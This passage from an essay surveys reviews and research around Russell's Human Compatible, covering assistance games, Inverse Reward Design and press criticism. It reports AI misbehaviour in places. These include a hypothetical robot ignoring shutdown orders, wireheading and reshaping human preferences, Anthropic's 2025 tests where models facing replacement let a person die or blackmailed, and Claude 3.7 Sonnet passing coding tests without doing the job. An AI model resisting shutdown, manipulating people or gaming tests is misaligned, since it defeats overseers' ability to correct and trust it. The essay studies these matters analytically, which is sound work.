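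Shah thought Russell's answer could work in principle but had two doubts about it in practice. One was whether any computer could do the calculations. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, is the best evidence so far that large assistance games are manageable. Its assistant helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible structures the person has in mind. The assistant combines a search over future moves with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards. In a study with human participants, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish building. The task is far more complex than the paperclips and staples example. But the researchers chose the set of possible goals, and every goal is a building, so the result does little to answer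 Carey's objection.

Shah also had doubts because people's preferences change over time. The basic assistance game keeps the human's preferences fixed, so a robot built on it has to treat a change of mind as a mistake or as new evidence about the old preferences. Russell still listed this as an open problem in 2022. He asked whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022 or those they will have in 2035, and warned that it might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

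A harder problem is that the machine expands its hypotheses only when they explain the evidence badly. Carey described a robot that can't tell two actions apart. The human always chooses the better one and the robot's predictions always come true, but when the robot takes over, it does the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely, because nothing in its experience would prompt it to look for another hypothesis.

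The commenter who distrusted universal priors had a broader version of this in mind. A machine might predict people very well using concepts so unlike ours that "human" and "killed" aren't natural categories in its model. Someone replied that this would count as a wrong belief about the reward. The first commenter was uneasy about calling it "wrong", because the word suggests a mistake that more data would reveal.

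Russell had heard a similar argument on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, where the interviewer raised the researcher Stuart Armstrong's work on inferring preferences from irrational behaviour. It's logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing winning moves. Russell wasn't worried, because people infer each other's preferences reasonably well by assuming a minimum of rationality. Someone who picks a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal wants the money. That works among people, who mostly agree on what the options are, but it's less reassuring for a machine with alien concepts, which may not see the choice as one between coal and money.

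In 2022 Russell wrote that a robot solving an assistance game is guaranteed to do people no harm on average "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior (the support is the set of hypotheses it doesn't rule out). Carey had been asking what happens when those assumptions fail.

### Treating a reward function as evidence

Under Russell's third principle, a designer's reward function is one more piece of human behaviour. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues worked out what a robot should conclude from it.

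"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function, called the proxy, and checks that it produces good behaviour on maps of dirt and grass, but she never thinks about lava. A robot that takes the proxy literally will drive through any lava between it and the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each path by its features, such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward function by a list of weights on those features. Let $w^*$ be the weights Alice really wants, $\tilde w$ the ones she writes down, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is

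$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average features the robot collects when it follows $\tilde w$ in training, so $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is that behaviour's score by Alice's true standards. The parameter $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. Alice is likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in training, regardless of how the robot would behave elsewhere.

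Bayes' rule turns this round to give the robot's beliefs about the true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

The last term is the prior. $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies Alice could have written, which stops a reward function from looking likely just because it scores every path highly. Calculating it takes a lot of computation because each proxy requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations. In one, the robot acts as if Alice gave it $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour her proxy produces in training, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

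A true reward that ignores lava and one that punishes it heavily give the same values for the exponential and for $\tilde Z$, because the training maps contain no lava. Their relative probability therefore stays the same as in the prior. This robot correctly learns nothing about lava from Alice's silence, whereas a literal robot would conclude that she is indifferent to it.

That isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot assigns equal probability to a step on lava being worth −20, 0 or +20, the average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short cut just as the literal robot does. The same averaging leads to fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot cautious. It samples reward functions from its beliefs and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them, so it goes round the lava because a step there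 could be worth −20.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in a grid world called Lavaland, counting how often the robot touched lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map was 5 per cent lava. With simple features that identified each terrain, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava. In another version, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed in training, but lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. The literal robot trusted one sensor and often went for the lava. The cautious robot did better, heading for the place where both sensors showed the target.

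A more realistic test gave the robot 50 numbers for each square and no lava detector. When the researchers fitted the proxy directly to those numbers, using 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, the cautious robot still avoided the lava. When they instead ran the numbers through a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling some lava as the target, and its labels left out most of the evidence that anything was unusual.

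Shah really liked "Inverse Reward Design" as an example of Russell's third principle, and said it made him think about how much information a reward function contains. But he pointed out that the robot avoids lava because it combines its beliefs with caution, and that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this in almost the same words. The robot can use the inference to identify what it doesn't know, but needs a separate rule for how to act on that uncertainty.

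Their cautious planner also needs a baseline to compare each path with, because a worst case is only bad relative to some alternative. The best baseline they tried was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. They suspected this was because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. Trying to repeat what worked in training could be a poor default in a very unfamiliar place.

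The method also has the problem Carey described. It works only if the prior includes something close to the true reward, and the experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no such sum would capture what Alice wants. The model also treats her errors as random, though designers may all tend to forget the same things.

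For the gold, Shah suggested safe exploration or some other source of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key. A robot that can ask doesn't have to treat everything new as dangerous, provided someone is available to answer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which Shah co-wrote, has the designer choose between reward functions. Its method selects the questions expected to reveal most about the true reward, and it substantially outperformed the original method in test environments.

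## How the press reviews differed

Hardly any of this technical argument reached newspaper readers. Most press reviewers liked the book. The hostile ones mostly attacked the idea that machines much smarter than people are possible and could be dangerous, which the forum reviewers took for granted.

Ian Sample of the *Guardian* called *Human Compatible* the most important book on AI that year, and Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* praised its rigour and dry humour. Mark Vernon wrote in "AI and forgetting being human", his *Church Times* review, that Russell avoids unnecessary hype and offers ideas that will interest both specialists and general readers. James McConnachie of *The Times* thought the book significant, but found the technical parts too hard and the philosophical parts too easy.

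### Whether superintelligence makes sense

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for *Nature* in *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019). He called the book a major stride in AI studies, especially for its emphasis on ethics, and thought Russell wrote incisively about the misuse of AI. The rest of the review is scathing, and Book Marks, a website that sorts press reviews by verdict, lists it as a pan.

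Leslie's main complaint was that the definition of intelligence in Russell's standard model reduced it to skill at choosing means to an end, and led Russell into absurd examples. In these, a robot roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child, an AI gives everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and another suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Leslie saw no intelligence in these machines. He also thought Russell was inconsistent, because Russell comes close to admitting elsewhere that intelligence involves more than achieving goals.

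The charge of inconsistency may be fair, but a machine that can suffocate everyone is dangerous whatever people call it. Leslie also accused Russell of championing a misguided definition, when the book's main proposal is to stop building machines to that definition. Kanta Dihal also confused Russell's definitions in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a 2020 review for *Physics Today*. Dihal quoted his definition of a beneficial machine, one that can be expected to achieve our objectives, as his definition of intelligence, and found it confusing.

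The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a more specific argument in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, an essay for the *New York Times*. She discussed Russell's example of a climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by getting rid of people. She thought Russell had built on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, under which a machine far exceeds the best human brains even in general wisdom and social skills. She argued that the system in the example doesn't fit this definition, because it lacks the common sense to see that people don't want to be killed to fix the climate.

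Mitchell thought this combination was incoherent. She argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that the emotions and biases people regard as defects may be part of what makes it general. In her view, a machine with general intelligence would develop its objectives by being embedded in human society, and its common sense and values would temper how it pursued them. She said she believed this but couldn't prove it.

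She also doubted that such a machine would keep a computer's speed and precision. She cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Neurons constantly perform complex calculations, but people can't use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. Today's language models support this to some extent, since they can get long multiplications wrong even though their hardware does arithmetic perfectly. But a model can write and run a short program to do the calculation, so it still gets the computer's speed.

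Her claim about common sense is easier to test now than it was in 2019. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested AI models in an invented scenario where they faced replacement, and several chose to let a person die to prevent it. In related tests, models often wrote that blackmailing someone was unethical and then did it. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave few good options, and people dispute what the results show about the models' motives. In a more ordinary case, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks in 2025, for instance by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job.

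These models had plenty of common-sense knowledge. If asked to bring down carbon dioxide, they wouldn't propose killing everyone. But Mitchell's argument required a capable machine's values to restrain it, and these models' values often didn't. She could defend her claim by replying that these systems aren't generally intelligent yet, but people would still have to deal with capable machines that misbehave.

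Mitchell made a stronger point when she said that people won't be able to simply insert objectives into a machine. Shah's worry about inner alignment starts from a similar premise, but he saw a further source of danger, while Mitchell expected society to supply good values along the way. Her prediction that general AI would take many decades, if not centuries, looks weaker. She also wrote that machines remained far below people outside narrow domains like chess and Go, which no longer describes them well.

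Russell answers people who think "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and Scott Alexander quoted his answer with delight in *Book Review*. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank it. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans. By Kelly's argument, then, humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. Alexander pointed out that Russell needs a much weaker claim than Bostrom's, only that technology will keep advancing until AI is smarter than people. Russell's case doesn't require a sudden leap in ability or swarms of tiny robots. These arguments count against Leslie's complaint about definitions, but they don't address Mitchell's question about whether a smarter machine would also be more sensible.

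The forum side also had sceptics. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, Robin Hanson doubted that anyone could usefully prepare so early. Under Alexander's review, the commenter Hyman Rosen dismissed worry about superintelligence as "100% bunk" and said no argument would change his mind. He argued that a machine's motivation will emerge unpredictably from its design, so current safety work won't apply to it. Another commenter, emiliobumachar, replied by imagining the year 2320, when engineers have built a superintelligent computer without considering safety. Just before they switch it on, a separate team arrives with a box-shaped "Alignment Module" to bolt onto the side. If that sounds implausible even in 300 years, emiliobumachar argued, then some of the safety work has to come before the design.

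### The review Shah left out

Shah nearly included the hostile review in his newsletter to present both sides, but he couldn't follow it. His best guess was that the reviewer thought superintelligence would never arrive, possibly because they didn't consider intelligence a coherent concept. If that was the whole argument, he would have left the review out anyway, because people in the field had heard the objection more than enough.

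The comment doesn't name the review, but it was probably Leslie's, which had appeared on 2 October. It can't have been Mitchell's essay, which came out on 31 October, 12 days after the newsletter reached the forums. Someone replied to Shah that the reviewer had also made a mistake by implying that an AI whose behaviour seems unintelligent is nothing to worry about. That fits Leslie's remarks about the cat and the tumours very well.

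Leaving the review out of the newsletter was reasonable, since its argument about intelligence is hard to follow. But if the review was Leslie's, readers also missed a clearer point. Leslie thought the real control problem was how to rein in the "triumphalist creators" of increasingly autonomous systems. That could be true whether or not superintelligence arrives, and someone who fears superintelligence has even more reason to care about who is building it.

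### How reviewers described the remedy

Sample's review in the *Guardian* described Russell's solution most boldly, saying that machines in doubt about their goals "will never object to being shut down". The off-switch theorem supports this claim only under certain conditions, such as when the human makes no mistakes.

Steven Poole was more modest in his *Spectator* review, *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* (2019), telling readers that he was simplifying a lot. He wrote that Russell would avoid giving the machine goals at all and would build in "epistemic humility", so that it works out what to do by observing what people prefer. Poole noted that some people have evil preferences, but he thought the idea sounded like a start.

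The verdict is sensible, but the description omits that Russell's machine has a goal, though an uncertain one. Without one, it would have no reason to ask before acting or to consider whether shutting down would be better for anyone.

John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, reviewed *Human Compatible* for *Times Higher Education* and was the most careful of the three. He called Russell's principles a "potential strategy" and expected that building benevolent, unbiased AI would remain a profound challenge far into the future. He also raised the worry that people might hand so much over to machines that they lose their autonomy, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Shah's long summary gave this worry a single sentence. Gilbey reported that Russell expects the solution to be cultural rather than technical.

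Alexander's account was nearly as rosy as Sample's in places. In his example, an AI starts turning his dog into paperclips. When he shouts and lunges for the off switch, the AI takes this as evidence that it is making things worse, so it stays still, "happy to be turned off". But he also warned readers that the mathematics was controversial and that he had skipped it.

He did explain one difficulty with learning preferences. Suppose a robot has excellent evidence that someone values a paperclip at 80 cents, but she values it that much only at weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. The robot will never discover this if it never considers the possibility, but if it considers every possibility, it might learn only that she values a paperclip at 80 cents at 12:08 a.m. on 14 January while standing in her bedroom. Russell admitted there was "no working example" of a system that solves this, but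 said that current thinking about machine learning covers the general idea. Alexander found that answer half meaningless and half reassuring. A prior like the one Shah suggested would make the bedroom theory unlikely, but someone would still have to decide what counts as simple.

Alexander also credited Russell with solving wireheading, where a machine seizes control of its reward instead of doing the work. A strong enough robot that gets its reward from hearing "thank you" could hold its owner at gunpoint and demand a million thank-yous. For Russell's robot, the words are only evidence that it has done well, and thanks given at gunpoint are no evidence of that. A commenter called zzzzort pointed out that this may stop the AI from wireheading itself, but not necessarily from wireheading the human, for example by changing them into someone who is easier to please.

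Another commenter, Murphy, described what might go wrong if designers forbade the machine to change anyone's preferences. In Murphy's example, the AI discovers a race of mole-people with a rich culture. Its owner has never heard of them and so has no preferences about them, and telling the owner might create some. The AI therefore says nothing and turns the mole-people into paperclips. Murphy also expected trouble if the machine instead asked what a much wiser version of its owner would want. The wiser version might decide that the owner's dog wasn't very important compared with some goal that the actual owner finds bizarre.

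### Present harms

Dihal, who leads a Cambridge project on the stories people tell about AI, objected mainly that too many people write about superintelligence when there are more pressing problems, such as algorithmic injustice. The review opens with Russell's anecdote about a World Economic Forum meeting where he guessed, strictly off the record, that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had published an article about his remark, with pictures of Terminator robots.

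Dihal thought the children were much more likely to end up rubbing sticks together for fire, after catastrophic global warming or a world war. The review gives no figures for this. Even if Dihal is right, how many people should study a risk depends on how many already do, as well as on its size. According to Dihal, Russell accepts that too much attention to superintelligence could leave too little for work on other threats from AI.

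Russell and Dihal disagree mostly about how many people should work on the problem, and a joke of Alexander's, which Russell quotes at the end of his chapter on the AI debate, shows how small the difference is. In the joke, the sceptics say we should get a couple of bright people to work on the early parts of the problem, but shouldn't panic. The believers say we shouldn't panic, but should get a couple of bright people to work on the early parts of the problem. Dihal agreed, and wanted the stress to fall on "a few".

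Leslie and Dihal both thought Russell neglected what AI was already doing well. Leslie mentioned disease detection and disaster relief, and Dihal mentioned weather forecasts and climate projections. But both approved of how he handled present-day harms, and Leslie considered the chapter on misuse central to the book. Alexander wrote that this chapter was "probably supposed to be an irrelevant middle chapter" and thought it exaggerated several of the harms.

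He began with deepfakes, AI-made videos of things that never happened. He wrote that they had been around for a couple of years with no consequences worse than a few teenagers making pornography. He couldn't see why a forged video of a president ordering a nuclear strike was more dangerous than a forged memo. He said the best-known cases of algorithmic bias amount to algorithms failing to satisfy several conflicting definitions of fairness at once, which is impossible for humans too. He also thought the evidence so far was against the idea that automation was destroying jobs.

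Social media is Russell's chief example of a simple objective already doing damage. He argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks learns to make users more predictable, which in practice makes their politics more extreme. Alexander cited a study that found social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and recent work suggesting that YouTube's recommendations might even make viewers less radical. But he warned that correlational studies are always bad and that YouTube's earlier algorithm, which the research didn't cover, may have been much worse. If Alexander was right, Russell loses a vivid example, but a badly chosen objective could still do harm elsewhere.

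The remark about pornography now looks the most mistaken, because fake sexual images of real people turned out to be seriously harmful in themselves. In 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish them without consent. A LessWrong commenter had already argued that Alexander was focusing on the wrong thing. The commenter thought that fake video might not matter much, but that a general and reliable method of fakery would, for instance if someone used it to design counterfeit pills that pass basic tests.

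### Respectability and honesty

Alexander dwelt on a chapter he considered minor because he thought the book was important partly as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had played that role since 2014, but Bostrom is a philosopher and his book is full of outrageous scenarios, while Russell had written the standard AI textbook. Turner made a similar point at the start of *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* by quoting praise from two winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, one of whom said the book had made them a convert.

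Alexander was most impressed by how normal *Human Compatible* sounded. He could imagine his mother reading it and nodding along without being startled. Russell includes all the strange ideas but spends most of his time on current technology and on a robot butler that shops and books appointments. Alexander thought Russell could report aliens landing on the White House lawn in a way that readers would find interesting before turning to the sports page.

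Discussing present harms contributes to this effect because readers have already heard that AI is causing trouble, so Russell only has to add that future AI will cause more. Alexander conceded that careful readers will see that Russell knows most of the objections, but he thought others would miss this. He worried that people who join in every panic about AI might have no credibility left when they need it, then partly dismissed this worry because society never seems to punish anyone for being wrong. He concluded that it was probably a brilliant strategy with no downsides, though it still gave him a visceral "ick" reaction.

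In the first comment under the review, Zack M. Davis told Alexander to listen to that reaction. Alexander had treated honesty as a way to keep people's trust. Davis thought it also mattered because other people need accurate information. If writers report the evidence that convinced them, readers can combine it with whatever else they know and decide for themselves. Davis also questioned a claim Alexander had mentioned in passing, that $3,000 can save a life, and the replies turned into an argument about malaria nets. Davis reposted the comment on LessWrong, wondered whether that example had been a mistake, and repeated that people shouldn't accept small distortions to avoid scaring away powerful allies.

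Alexander had raised the possibility that the normal tone took no special talent, and that Russell might just have been describing how he came to be worried himself. A LessWrong commenter who had talked with Russell thought this was mostly right, and said the book's story was also closer to their own reasons for believing in the risk than the traditional futurist story was. If so, the calm way Russell leads up to superintelligence meets Davis's standard well, but that doesn't excuse him where he made deepfakes or social media sound worse than the evidence showed.
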